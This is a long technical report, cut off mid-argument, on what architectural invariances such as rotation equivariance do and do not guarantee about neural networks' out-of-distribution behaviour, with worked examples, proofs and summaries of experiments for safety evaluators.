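# Certifying out-of-distribution generalisation of neural networks: what built-in invariances guarantee and how far safety tests can rely on them

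## What is to be certified, and the ideas needed to do it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Developers then test the network on further examples from the same source. A good score is evidence about future inputs only if they come from that source too, and often they do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) treats such shift as normal and gives everyday examples, including scans from another hospital's machine, lane markings in another city and speakers with another accent. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds the example of a self-driving car in conditions that its training data lacked. Out-of-distribution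 generalisation means good performance on inputs like these. To certify it is to prove something about that performance, rather than estimate it from a sample as a test does.

An evaluator may have to decide whether to rely on a network that has passed its tests but will receive inputs unlike the ones in those tests. The developer argues that the architecture, the fixed wiring in which the weights sit, rules out a certain kind of failure, such as a diagnosis that changes when the scan is rotated. This claim may well be true, and even provable. The evaluator still needs to know how many of the unfamiliar inputs it covers, and in particular whether the invariance holds only for the transformations that the developer encoded.

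### Transformations, groups and orbits

A transformation is a rule that turns one input into another, such as rotating an image or reordering a list. A set of transformations is a group if combining any two of them, or undoing any one, gives a transformation that is also in the set. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) gives the example of rotating a square by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Two quarter turns make a half turn, which is in the set, and a three-quarter turn undoes a quarter turn.

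Many sets of transformations that matter in practice do not meet this definition. Rotations of at most 30 degrees are not a group, because two rotations of 20 degrees combine into one of 40. Blurs are not a group either, because a heavy blur cannot be reliably undone. This report uses the looser term "transformation family" for all the transformations of one kind, indexed by a parameter such as an angle, a scale factor or a blur width, whether or not they form a group.

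The orbit of an input under a group of transformations is the set of everything those transformations can turn it into. For example, under the group of all rotations about the origin, the orbit of the point (3, 4) in the plane is the circle of radius 5, because the point lies at distance √(9 + 16) = 5 from the origin and rotation preserves that distance. The orbit contains (5, 0), (−4, 3) and (0, −5), but not (6, 8), which lies on the circle of radius 10.

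Take a classifier that receives only the radius and answers "near" when the radius is below some threshold. It gives the same answer for (3, 4) as for every other point on the same circle around the origin, whatever threshold it learned in training. This property is called invariance: f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x, where g·x is the transformed input. There is a mathematical reason for using the radius. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, recall a classical theorem that any polynomial function of a set of vectors that is invariant to rotations and reflections depends only on their inner products. For the single point (3, 4), the only inner product is with itself, 3² + 4² = 25, which is the radius squared.

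Equivariance is the more general property that transforming the input changes the output in a known, matching way, f(g·x) = g·f(x). *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Jespersen, 2026) gives the example of a rotated molecule. Its total energy stays the same (invariance), while the force on each atom turns with the molecule (equivariance). Many architectures use equivariant layers followed by a final invariant step.

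### How a network comes to be invariant

A transformation is encoded when the architecture fixes its effect on the output, whatever the weights. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) describes encoding as restricting the functions the network can learn to those with the symmetry. Weight sharing, averaging and canonicalisation can all impose this restriction, but data augmentation, which is very common in practice, cannot.

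**Weight sharing.** A layer of an image network is equivariant under shifts if, when a dog moves across the picture, the layer's response to the dog moves with it. Jespersen shows that a local linear operation has this property only if it applies the same weights at every position. Such an operation is a convolution, the standard building block of image networks. A final pooling step, such as averaging over all positions, discards the position and makes the output invariant. The same reasoning for unordered sets leads to layers that treat each item as "itself plus one shared aggregation over the rest".

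**Averaging over the group.** Any trained network can also be made invariant by running it on every transformed copy of the input and averaging the outputs. In *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) prove that this invariance is exact for finite groups and for compact ones such as all rotations, because transforming the input first only reorders the terms of the average. However, the average must cover the whole group. For example, averaging x⁴, where x is the first coordinate, over the four quarter turns gives (81 + 256 + 81 + 256)/4 = 168.5 at both (3, 4) and (−4, 3), but 312.5 at (5, 0), which is on the same circle. This average is invariant to quarter turns and to no other rotation. For a continuous group of rotations, developers usually average over a random sample, so the result is only approximately invariant. For groups such as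 all rescalings, which have no upper limit, a uniform average does not exist.

**Canonicalisation** turns each input to a standard pose before the main network receives it. For example, rotating every point onto the positive horizontal axis sends (3, 4), and every other point at distance 5 from the origin, to (5, 0), so anything computed afterwards is invariant to rotation. Panigrahi and Mondal (2024), in *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance*, state that the step that estimates the pose must be equivariant. Using an ordinary network for this step breaks the guarantee. Tai, Bailis and Valiant (2019), in *Equivariant Transformer Networks*, trained one on 50,000 rotated digits, and its angle estimates were consistent only approximately and within a limited range. They fix this by switching to polar coordinates, where a rotation becomes a shift, which a convolution can handle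 equivariantly. For small groups, such as the four quarter-turns of an image, Panigrahi and Mondal use an ordinary network to score all four rotated copies and keep the one with the lowest score. Giving the input a quarter-turn only reorders the copies, so the system keeps the same one unless there is a tie for the lowest score.

**Data augmentation.** The developer leaves the architecture unchanged and adds transformed copies of the examples to the training data. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) formulates this as averaging the data over orbits. Augmentation encourages invariance but does not enforce it, and Tai and colleagues point out that the learned invariance carries "no guarantee" for data outside the training set. Evaluators are likely to encounter learned invariance often, since Santos-Escriche and colleagues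 note that AlphaFold3, the protein-structure system, dropped the architectural equivariance of AlphaFold2 and that many other scientific models have followed.

Panigrahi and Mondal fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset. They then measured its accuracy on the original test images and on all four of their quarter-turn rotations.

| Network | Original images | All four rotations |
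|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.33% | 69.72% |
| Augmented with rotated copies | 95.76% | 94.77% |
| Canonicalised, equivariant pose network | 96.19% | 96.18% |
| Canonicalised, ordinary network scoring each rotation | 97.16% | 97.16% |

The four rotations include the original position, so the plain network's average implies roughly 60% on the turned copies. Augmentation recovers nearly all of the loss, which explains its popularity. It still leaves a gap of one point on these photographs and gives no bound on the gap for others. Matching averages do not prove invariance either, since a network could get different images wrong at different angles and still score the same. The reason to believe a canonicalised network is invariant is its construction, and the table is only consistent with that invariance.

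### Two kinds of novelty

The term "out of distribution" is too broad. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that this ambiguity creates risk, because people may believe they have made general progress when it holds only in limited cases. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that learn by trial and reward, where the term doesn't specify whether the starting conditions, observations, dynamics or reward changed. A safety claim that rests on a symmetry needs only a coarser division than these.

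The first kind of novelty is an unfamiliar input under a familiar transformation. A network trained on rotated handwritten digits meets a rotated picture of a shoe. If the architecture encodes rotation, the invariance holds for the shoe as well, because the equation f(g·x) = f(x) places no condition on x. (The network may of course have no idea what a shoe is.)

The evidence on learned invariance is mixed. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) found that as a network's predictions became steadier under rotations of digits, they became less steady under rotations of clothing. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that augmentation improved invariance to shifts mainly for images prepared in the same way as the training images. Two other papers are more favourable to augmentation. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural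 Networks Invariant* (2022) found that learned rotation invariance carries over mildly to out-of-distribution data, but suggests that equivariant architectures may be safer where invariance is critical. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) calls the learned invariance fairly robust, based on experiments with two-layer networks, which are much simpler than deployed systems.

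The second kind is an unfamiliar transformation. When the same network receives a blurred or stretched digit, its encoded rotations do not by themselves determine its output.

An intermediate case of learned invariance arises when a transformation is of a kind seen in training but larger than any seen there. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on three-dimensional shapes with small rotations, shifts or rescalings, and tested it on larger ones. The invariance extended beyond the training range, though shifts were the hardest of the three. This is an experimental finding about particular networks and shapes, whereas an encoded group includes its large transformations from the start.

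Nearly every distribution shift can be described as a transformation of the training data, so a developer's description of a shift in those terms gives an evaluator very little information. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) models distribution shift as a set of transformations that leave the correct label unchanged. It cites a theorem that, under mild assumptions, for any source and target distributions of numerical inputs, some transformation maps the source to the target. The evaluator therefore has to determine whether the transformation belongs to the encoded group.

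### A certificate, a measurement and a right answer

A certificate is a proof, exact or at a stated confidence, that a property holds for every input in a stated set or every distribution in a stated class. In *When to Trust AI* (2023), Kwiatkowska and Zhang express the exact version as a requirement that every input satisfying a precondition produces an output satisfying a postcondition. If the precondition covers the inputs near a given input and the postcondition is that the prediction stays the same, the proof certifies a region around that input. Verification can also end with a counterexample or without a conclusion.

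An evaluator who tests the radius classifier at a thousand points on the circle learns about those points and can make statistical inferences only about further points sampled in the same way. But because the classifier receives only the radius, it must give the same output at every point on any given circle. *Certified World Models* (2026) draws the same contrast for networks that predict how an environment will evolve. Checking a few basic symmetries certifies an equivariant model for all their combinations, up to a limit on how far ahead it predicts, while an unconstrained model can be certified only in a thin region around its training data.

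The usual measurement is the equivariance error, the gap between the output on a transformed input and the output that exact symmetry requires. Petrache and Trivedi define it as the largest gap over all inputs. A test covers only some inputs, so it gives a lower bound on that maximum. Small errors can also add up. If a 10-degree rotation can move the output by ε, nine such rotations, which make a quarter turn, can move it by up to 9ε. Even networks built for a symmetry can show some error. *EquiVLA* (2026), a robot-control model designed for eight rotations, has a measured error of 0.284. This is about 27 times lower than the error of the unconstrained model it started from, and *EquiVLA* attributes the remaining error to the coarse grid used by its vision component.

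None of this shows that the output is correct. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give two definitions that are easy to confuse. Local robustness requires the true label throughout a neighbourhood of the input. The maximal safe radius is the distance over which the network's own decision stays the same, even if that decision is wrong. Invariance likewise concerns whether the output stays the same, not whether it is correct. If "near" ought to mean closer than 4 and training put the threshold at 6, the radius classifier is wrong at (3, 4) and at every other point on the same circle. If the task is to tell the upper half of the plane from the lower, then (3, 4) and (3, −4) need different answers, and no choice of weights will make the radius classifier produce them. Averaging can also remove everything useful from a function. The first coordinate, averaged over the four quarter turns, is 0 at every point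 of the plane, which is invariant but useless. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) points out that a symmetry also does not determine how well a network separates inputs from different orbits.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained models on a limited range of orientations to predict the next state of three-dimensional point clouds. Outside that range, an unconstrained model's error rose about 17-fold, while the equivariant model's error stayed at about 0.43 at every orientation, on a scale where 1 is the error of predicting that nothing changes. Wang concludes that equal error across orientations carries a model's competence to new orientations but does not create that competence. The paper is a single-author preprint with laptop-scale experiments, but this conclusion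 does not depend on scale.

### The order of the work

The evaluator first derives what the built-in symmetry guarantees and what it implies for a transformation that nobody encoded. Both results rest on assumptions, so the evaluator next checks that the task and the data really have the symmetry, and then that the trained network, as it runs, has the invariance its designers intended. Measuring behaviour under the remaining transformations is worthwhile only after these checks, as is certifying it, one family of transformations at a time, where a method exists. The results go into a test suite whose stated conclusion should be no broader than its evidence. Language models come last because with text it is much less clear which transformations should leave the answer unchanged.

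## Work out what the built-in symmetry guarantees

Suppose a classifier is invariant under a transformation g, so that f(g·x) = f(x), and the correct label also stays the same under g. Then the classifier is right on g·x exactly when it is right on x. For example, if g is a rotation and the classifier misclassifies 20 of 1,000 upright scans, it misclassifies the same 20 at every other angle, and no others. An evaluator can therefore apply an error rate established on upright scans to scans at any angle. Testing rotated copies would check the code but add no information about accuracy.

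Networks that predict motion need a longer argument, because their output should rotate when the input does. Wang gives this argument for a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change when a robot or other agent acts on it. The model's encoder E turns the state of the environment into a list of numbers, the internal representation. Its predictor f computes the next state's representation from this one and an action.

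### Why the error is the same everywhere on an orbit

Write g·a for a transformed action and ρ(g) for the matrix by which g acts on the internal representation. The proof needs four hypotheses.

1. The encoder is equivariant: E(g·x) = ρ(g)E(x).
2. The predictor is equivariant: f(ρ(g)z, g·a) = ρ(g)f(z, a) for every representation z and action a.
3. The action on the internal representation preserves length: ‖ρ(g)v‖ = ‖v‖ for every v.
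4. The world has the symmetry too: if action a takes state s to s′, then g·a takes g·s to g·s′.

Wang numbers only the first three and introduces the fourth while describing the test procedure, which treats a rotated transition as another valid transition. *Certified World Models*, by the same author, lists it alongside the others. The fourth is easy to overlook, and it is the only one of the four that cannot be confirmed by inspecting the network.

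Now take one transition, in which action a leads from s to s′. The model's error is ‖f(E(s), a) − E(s′)‖, the distance between the representation it predicted and the representation of what actually happened. Apply g to the whole transition:

- The true next state is now g·s′ (hypothesis 4), and its representation is ρ(g)E(s′) (hypothesis 1).
- The predictor receives ρ(g)E(s) (hypothesis 1) and returns ρ(g)f(E(s), a) (hypothesis 2).
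- The difference between the two is ρ(g)[f(E(s), a) − E(s′)], which is the old error vector multiplied by ρ(g). Its length has not changed (hypothesis 3).

The proof doesn't use the weights, so the result holds before and after training. Wang states it for a relative error, which is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance the representations actually moved. Always predicting "no change" therefore gives a relative error of 1. The divisor is constant on orbits for the same reason the error is.

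In a simple example, the state is a point in the plane and its coordinates are the internal representation. At each step, the world doubles the point's distance from the origin, but the model multiplies it by only 1.5. The point (3, 4) moves to (6, 8) and the model predicts (4.5, 6), an error of 2.5. Rotating the starting point by a quarter turn gives (−4, 3), which moves to (−8, 6). The model predicts (−6, 4.5), so the error is again 2.5. The relative error is 2.5²/5² = 0.25 in both cases.

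If we add a wind that pushes every point one unit to the right, the same network's errors become 3.2 at (3, 4) and 1.8 at (−4, 3), because hypothesis 4 fails. If there is no wind but the representation stores ten times the horizontal coordinate, the physical predictions stay the same, but the errors become 15.1 and 20.1 because hypothesis 3 fails. Hypothesis 3 holds by construction in Wang's networks, because the representation is a stack of ordinary two- or three-dimensional vectors and a rotation turns all of them together.

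Error measured inside the representation leaves out anything the encoder discards. Wang's encoder for three-dimensional objects subtracts the object's centre, so the error does not reflect where the object is, and planning required a separate channel to track position. An evaluator should check whether the encoder preserves the quantity that matters for safety.

### What the experiments add

Wang trained each model on a limited range of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees about one axis, then tested it on a single set of held-out transitions rotated into other orientations. The reported figure is the error in the worst unseen orientation divided by the error in the seen ones. The baseline was an unconstrained network with 4.5 to 7.4 times as many weights, trained on the same range without augmentation.

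The two-dimensional task was PushT, a simulator in which a robot pushes a block around a table. The three-dimensional task used synthetic point clouds that moved by an exactly symmetric rule. Wang also used 1,240 recorded movements of a real robot arm, from 40 episodes of the DROID dataset. The arm pointed downwards in nearly all of them, so most orientations were new. For the arm, the ratio uses the average error over rotated copies instead of the worst.

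| Task | Equivariant model | Unconstrained model (median of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, 2D | 1.00 | 12.7 (range 9.8 to 15.2) |
| Point clouds, 3D | 1.00 | 17.2 (range 8.1 to 23.2) |
| Robot arm, turned about the vertical | 1.00 | 7.4 |
| Robot arm, all 3D rotations | 1.00 | 11.4 |

The proof forces every ratio in the column to be 1, so Wang treats these figures as a check that the code implements the symmetry and warns readers not to count them as independent evidence. Any deviation above 0.2% should point to a bug. However, in one further test, on a synthetic two-dimensional task, the equivariant model has a ratio of 1.17. The theorem rules this out if every orientation holds rotated copies of the same transitions, so an evaluator who found such a figure would need to check whether the test samples differed between orientations or the code was wrong.

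The other column is the real finding, because its results could have come out differently. In block pushing, the unconstrained network still predicted the motion of the robot's own pusher fairly well at new orientations, with a relative error of 0.09. But its error on the block's rotation rose from 0.77 to 2.33, much worse than predicting no change. Wang's explanation is that the pusher's motion is nearly linear and so extrapolates, while nothing in the training slice determines how the block turns at other orientations.

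The sizes of these ratios deserve some caution. Wang gives absolute errors for the full internal representation in only one block-pushing run, where the unconstrained network was already a poor model, with an error of 1.14 on the orientations it had seen. Ratios reach 157 in another test because it shifts objects to coordinates far outside the training range. The equivariant model avoids this problem by subtracting the centre, which an ordinary network could also do. The orientation test rotates the recorded poses, commands and outcomes together on a computer, without moving a robot arm into the new orientations, so it assumes hypothesis 4 and cannot test it.

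It is fairer to compare the equivariant model with an unconstrained network trained on augmented data. When Wang gave the unconstrained network rotated copies covering the whole group, its ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. With more training data, its error across all orientations fell below the equivariant model's, but its equivariance error remained more than 100,000 times larger. Augmentation may therefore be better for a developer who wants a low average error, but one who has to promise the same behaviour for each input at every angle needs the equivariant architecture.

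Like this paper, *Certified World Models* is a small-scale, single-author preprint. The comparison figures in both papers could be very different for other tasks or larger networks.

### Equal error can still be large

The size of the error on an orbit depends on the training. In a separate series of runs, Wang trained both networks on the three-dimensional task with growing amounts of data from the same slice of orientations.

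| Training transitions | Equivariant, every orientation | Unconstrained, seen orientations | Unconstrained, all rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

A relative error of 0.43 is moderate at best. It is a ratio of squares, so the typical prediction missed by about two thirds of the distance the representation actually moved (√0.43 ≈ 0.66). On the orientations both networks had seen, the unconstrained network had half the relative error. If a developer reports only that a model "generalises to all orientations", the model may be equally mediocre on all of them, so the evaluator should first ask for the absolute error on the training orientations.

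More data from the same slice of orientations did not make the unconstrained network reliable across all rotations. When Wang let it train for longer, its error over all rotations fell to about 0.6 at 2,048 transitions, then rose to 0.96 at 8,192 as it fitted the seen orientations more closely. Covering the missing orientations did help. A large training set therefore can't replace augmentation or a built-in symmetry if all the data come from a small part of the orbit.

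The guarantee also does not extend beyond the symmetric component. Wang ran the block-pushing models inside a planner, a program that tries out sequences of actions in the model and executes the best one. With a planner that shared the rotational symmetry, the equivariant model's errors in turning the block at seen and unseen orientations differed by at most a ten-thousandth of a degree in all 48 tasks. The unconstrained model's error was 3.7 degrees larger at unseen orientations (95% interval 1.5 to 6.0).

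The original planner restricted actions to a square region, whose only rotational symmetries are quarter turns. With that planner, the equivariant model's result on a single task could differ by up to 34 degrees between orientations, although the differences averaged close to zero. The complete system was not equivariant, even though the network still was exactly. A safety claim about the system therefore requires every part between the sensor and the action to satisfy the hypotheses.

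### Combinations of transformations, and the converse

*Certified World Models* extends the result in two directions, the first of which is to predictions many steps ahead. A world model can make these by feeding each predicted representation back into the predictor. If rotating the starting state rotates the first prediction to match, it also rotates the second, and by induction every later one. The error after any number of steps is therefore also constant on the orbit, although it may grow with each step.

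Second, equivariance extends to combinations of transformations. If a model is equivariant under g₁ and under g₂, then f(g₁·(g₂·x)) = g₁·f(g₂·x) = g₁·(g₂·f(x)), so it is equivariant under g₂ followed by g₁. The other hypotheses combine in the same way, and a product of length-preserving matrices preserves length. So checking a few basic transformations, called generators, is enough to cover all their combinations. One experiment in *Certified World Models* uses six independent generators, each of which undoes itself when applied twice. Each is either applied or not, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and six checks certify all of them.

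This saving has two limits. First, checking a generator requires establishing that the hypotheses hold for it exactly and at every input, usually from the network's construction. Second, the checks cover only the transformations that the generators produce. For example, a one-degree rotation generates the 360 rotations by whole degrees, but not a half-degree rotation or a blur.

*Certified World Models* proves that a network must be equivariant if it has the constant-error property in every symmetric world. Suppose the network predicts c from a representation z. If no transformation in the group except the identity leaves z fixed, there is a symmetric world in which c is the correct prediction from z, and therefore ρ(g)c is the correct prediction from ρ(g)z for every transformation g in the group. In that world, the network's error at z is zero. Since its error is constant on the orbit, it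 is also zero at ρ(g)z, so the network predicts ρ(g)c there, as equivariance requires.

The words "every symmetric world" matter because equal measured errors on one task are weak evidence of a symmetry. For example, a model that always predicts that a point will move one unit to the right is not equivariant under rotation. Yet in a world where nothing moves, its error is exactly 1 at every point, so a test across orientations would find no variation in error. In a world that doubles distances from the origin, its error is 4.5 at (3, 4) but 5.8 at (−4, 3), which is the same point rotated by 90 degrees. *Certified World Models* similarly concludes that an unconstrained architecture cannot have the certificate by construction. Training may still produce a function with the symmetry, but someone then has to verify that function separately.

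### When objects interact

A developer may claim a larger symmetry than the world has, particularly when a scene contains several objects. If the objects do not affect each other, rotating one while leaving the rest alone gives another valid scene with a predictable outcome. Wang built a model for this case that encodes each object separately with the same equivariant network. Its error ratio was 1.00 when individual objects had new orientations. A model with the same separate encoding but no rotational symmetry had a median ratio of 16.7, so separate encoding alone was not enough.

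Wang then let the objects exert a turning force on each other that depended on their relative positions. Rotating one object alone now changes what happens to its neighbour, so the separate rotations are no longer symmetries of the world. The only remaining symmetries are moving or rotating the entire scene together and relabelling the objects, and the guarantee now covers only these changes. For example, the model's error for two cars approaching a crossing is the same whichever way the map is turned, but if only one car changes direction, the new scene is on a different orbit and the error may differ. The model's accuracy on new relative arrangements therefore depends on what it has learned from data.

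In this experiment too, the symmetric architecture was less accurate on the seen orientations, with a relative error of 0.30 against 0.07 for an unconstrained network given the same information about relative positions. Its simple equivariant layers could not multiply vectors together as the turning force requires. Richer layers reduced the equivariant model's error by about a quarter and kept the ratio at 1.00. When the whole scene was rotated, the unconstrained network's error rose about twelvefold.

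### Theorems about average error

Most of the theory of symmetric networks concerns a different quantity, the average error on inputs drawn from some distribution. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, compare any predictor with its average over the group. They show that, for squared error, averaging lowers the expected test error by exactly the mean square of what it removes from the predictor. This result requires that the correct answer has the symmetry, that any noise is independent of the input, and that the test distribution is symmetric, meaning each input is as common as its transformed copies.

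Averaging can increase the error if the last condition fails. Suppose that the correct output is 1 for every image, and that the group consists of doing nothing and turning the image upside down. A network trained on upright images outputs 1 for those and 5 for inverted ones, so its averaged version outputs 3 for both. If half of the test images are inverted, averaging reduces the mean squared error from (0 + 16)/2 = 8 to 4. This drop of 4 matches the formula, since averaging shifted each output by 2 and 2² = 4. If all the test images are upright, averaging still makes the network invariant but raises the error from 0 to 4.

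Elesedy and Zaidi also calculate the benefit for linear regression with d independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance. With n training examples, noise of variance σ² and n > d + 1, the expected advantage of the averaged model is σ²A/(n − d − 1), where A is the number of independent linear functions that the symmetry rules out. For example, with 10 inputs and 111 examples, A is 9 and the advantage is 0.09σ² if the answer does not depend on the order of the inputs. If the only symmetry is that the answer stays the same when one input changes sign, A is 1 and the advantage is 0.01σ². In both cases the advantage shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

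Petrache and Trivedi bound the gap between the average error on the training sample and the expected error on new inputs. For a finite group, the bound shrinks as though the sample size were multiplied by the number of transformations in the group. For a continuous group, the symmetry reduces the effective dimension of the data by the dimension of the group. For example, if the data have 10 dimensions and the group is rotations in space, which has three, the main term falls from n^(−1/10) to n^(−1/7), where n is the number of training examples. With ten million examples, the term falls from about 0.2 to 0.1, ignoring constants.

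Petrache and Trivedi's bound holds whether or not the data distribution is symmetric, so it applies more widely than Elesedy and Zaidi's formula. It does not cover reorderings of a list of arbitrary length, which they leave to future work. They also show that a model with more symmetry than the task may be unable to fit it, so their bound on total error is lowest at some intermediate amount of symmetry.

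Both results assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which limits their use to an evaluator worried about unfamiliar inputs. If that distribution is symmetric, every orientation is as common in training as in testing, so none is new. If it isn't, the bound covers only the orientations that occur in the distribution, in the same proportions. The constant-error theorem doesn't depend on a distribution. It compares a specific input with its transformed copy, even if that copy never occurred in training.

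In *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, Beck and Ochs connect the two kinds of result by replacing the uniform average over the group with one that weights each transformation by how often it occurs in the data. In the example with upright images, all the weight falls on the upright position, so the averaged network correctly outputs 1 everywhere. With this weighting, averaging never raises the expected error if the loss is convex and respects the symmetry. They tested a bound of this type on handwritten digits rotated by random angles of up to 90 degrees either way, which excludes upside-down digits. At 95% confidence, the bound was lower for an equivariant network than for an ordinary one of similar size. They warn that symmetry in the model alone only brings training and test error closer together, and that both may stay large.

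Beck and Ochs also prove that the average error of an equivariant model equals its average error on one representative from each orbit, as long as the correct answers and the loss respect the symmetry. So if a distribution shift only changes where inputs lie within their orbits, the average error stays exactly the same, however extreme the shift. The theorem gives no such guarantee if the mix of orbits changes. Suppose an invariant model has an average error of 0.1 on the circle of radius 5 and 0.5 on the circle of radius 10, and 90% of its inputs lie on the smaller circle. Its overall error is 0.14, however the inputs are rotated. If inputs move outwards until half lie on the larger circle, the error rises to 0.30.

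## Work out what follows for a transformation that was never encoded

A transformation the developer did not encode, such as a stretch or a blur, usually moves an input to a different orbit. A network can be exactly invariant to the encoded transformations, fit every training example, and still return any value on the new orbit.

### The bump argument

Let f be a continuous network with a numerical output that is invariant under a group G. Take a training input x and a transformation h outside G, and write x′ = h·x for the new input. The proof needs three assumptions:

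- No training input lies on the orbit of x′.
- G preserves distance, so moving two inputs by the same transformation leaves them as far apart as before.
- G is compact, as the group of all rotations is. This makes the orbit of x′ a closed set, so every input that is not on the orbit lies at some positive distance from it.

Now write d(z) for the distance from an input z to the nearest point on the orbit of x′.

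1. The function d is itself invariant. Applying a transformation from G to z and to the whole orbit only reshuffles the orbit and preserves all distances, so d(g·z) = d(z).
2. Every training input has a positive d. There are finitely many of them, so the smallest of these distances, r, is positive too.
3. Define a bump b(z) = max(0, 1 − d(z)/r). It equals 1 on the new orbit, falls to 0 at distance r and stays at 0 beyond that. It depends on z only through d, so it is invariant.
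4. Add a multiple of the bump to the network: f*(z) = f(z) + c·b(z). This function is still invariant. It agrees with f on all the training inputs and all their transformed copies, because b is 0 there. At x′ it equals f(x′) + c, and c can be any number.

For example, suppose the architecture encodes all rotations of the plane, the training inputs lie at distances 3, 5 and 8 from the origin, and the original network gives every point a score of 0.1. Doubling the point (3, 4) gives (6, 8), at distance 10. The nearest training circle has radius 8, so r = 2. With c = 0.8, the altered network scores 0.9 at (6, 8) and 0.5 at distance 9, but still 0.1 everywhere up to distance 8. Testing the training inputs at every angle would not distinguish the two networks.

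The construction also works for many new inputs at once, if d measures the distance to the nearest of their orbits. A network could therefore be right on every training example at every angle and wrong on every doubled copy, as long as no doubled copy lands on a training orbit. If the training set also had a point at distance 10, for example, the doubled copy of (3, 4) would lie on that point's circle, and the network would give both the same output. Correct results on held-out test inputs do not rule out such errors, because adding these inputs to those on which f and f* agree makes r smaller but still positive.

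The compactness assumption matters because invariance under a non-compact group can force invariance under transformations outside it. Suppose a developer encodes a rotation by one radian and all its repetitions, forwards and backwards. These never return exactly to the starting angle, but they come arbitrarily close to every other angle. A continuous network that is invariant under them must therefore be invariant under all rotations, including a half-radian turn, which is not in the group. Rotations by whole degrees form a finite group, which is compact, so invariance under them does not determine whether the network is invariant under a half-degree turn. The assumption about distance is less restrictive, because any compact group that acts by matrices preserves some measure of distance.

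*The Structure Gap* (Patel and Soltanalian, 2026) proves a similar result for finite groups without requiring the functions to be continuous. The result also covers equivariant networks, provided that at least two different outputs are possible at a point of the unseen orbit. This condition fails, for example, at the origin when a rotation-equivariant network outputs an arrow. Every rotation leaves the origin fixed, so the output there must be an arrow that no rotation changes. Only an arrow of length zero meets this requirement, so the symmetry determines the output without any data.

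They also give a lower bound on the error from unseen orbits. If the inputs fall into M equally common cells, such as orbits, each with a yes-or-no label unrelated to the others, then any method of learning from N examples has an expected error of at least ½(1 − 1/M)^N for some labelling. With 1,000 orbits, this bound is 18% after 1,000 examples and 0.3% after 5,000. These figures apply only when the test inputs come from the same source as the training data. If a new transformation sends every input to an orbit that this source never produces, the bound stays at 50% however many examples the developer collects.

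### Can a real architecture produce the bump?

An invariant network could, in principle, approximate the altered function f* as closely as one likes over a bounded region. *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks* (2018) proves this for any continuous invariant function when the group is compact, and f* is both continuous and invariant.

The theorem allows the network to be as large as necessary, but *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025) points out that practical networks have a fixed number of parameters and so are not universal. *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (2025) adds that such networks have "spurious constraints" beyond the symmetry itself, which come from the way equivariance interacts with linear layers. For example, *If you can distinguish, you can express* describes three architectures that can all tell two lists of numbers apart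 whenever one is not a reordering of the other, but that differ in which functions they can approximate when the lists have three or more numbers. According to *Separation Power of Equivariant Neural Networks* (2024), even which inputs a network can tell apart depends on design choices as well as on the group.

A particular architecture may therefore be unable to form the bump. The classifier that outputs "near" below some threshold radius is an extreme case. If it outputs "near" at distance 8, it must also output "near" at distance 5, whatever its training data. This guarantee covers shrinking, which nobody listed as an encoded transformation. But it comes only from the single threshold, so the developer has to state and prove it separately from the rotational symmetry.

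### Transformations that stay on the orbit

The bump argument requires the new input to lie on an unseen orbit, but some transformations never move an input to one. Reflecting the point (3, 4) in the horizontal axis gives (3, −4), which is also at distance 5 from the origin, so a rotation about the origin could have produced the same point. A rotation-invariant network must therefore give both points the same output, even though its developer never encoded reflections.

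With more than one point this can fail. Suppose point A is at (1, 0) and point B is at (0, 1), so that going from A to B is a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin. After the reflection, B is at (0, −1) and the turn is clockwise. No rotation of the plane makes a clockwise turn anticlockwise, so the reflected pair is on a different orbit. The same is true of a chiral molecule, which cannot be rotated onto its mirror image. A flat molecule such as water can be, by a rotation in space. Rotation invariance therefore covers reflection for water but not for a chiral molecule. An evaluator has to check the exception for the inputs in the claim rather than once for the transformation.

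It also helps to ask exactly which group the network is invariant under. SO(3) contains the rotations of space, and O(3) also contains the reflections. A network that receives only the distances between atoms is invariant under both, so it treats mirror images alike whether or not its developer wanted that.

Combinations of encoded transformations also stay on the orbit, and some are easy to miss. An architecture that encodes shifts and rotations about the origin also covers rotations about every other point. For instance, a quarter turn about (1, 0) is a quarter turn about the origin followed by a shift of (1, −1).

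An evaluator can show that a transformation is not a combination of the encoded ones by finding a quantity that all the encoded transformations preserve and the new one changes. Rotations, reflections and shifts all preserve the distances between an object's points, so every combination of them does too. A stretch changes those distances, so it cannot be a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts.

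### Landing close to the orbit

The remaining exception is a matter of degree. A bump that is both tall and narrow needs a steep slope, so a limit on how fast the output can change also limits the bump. Suppose the network satisfies |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. For any encoded transformation g, invariance gives f(x) = f(g·x), and therefore

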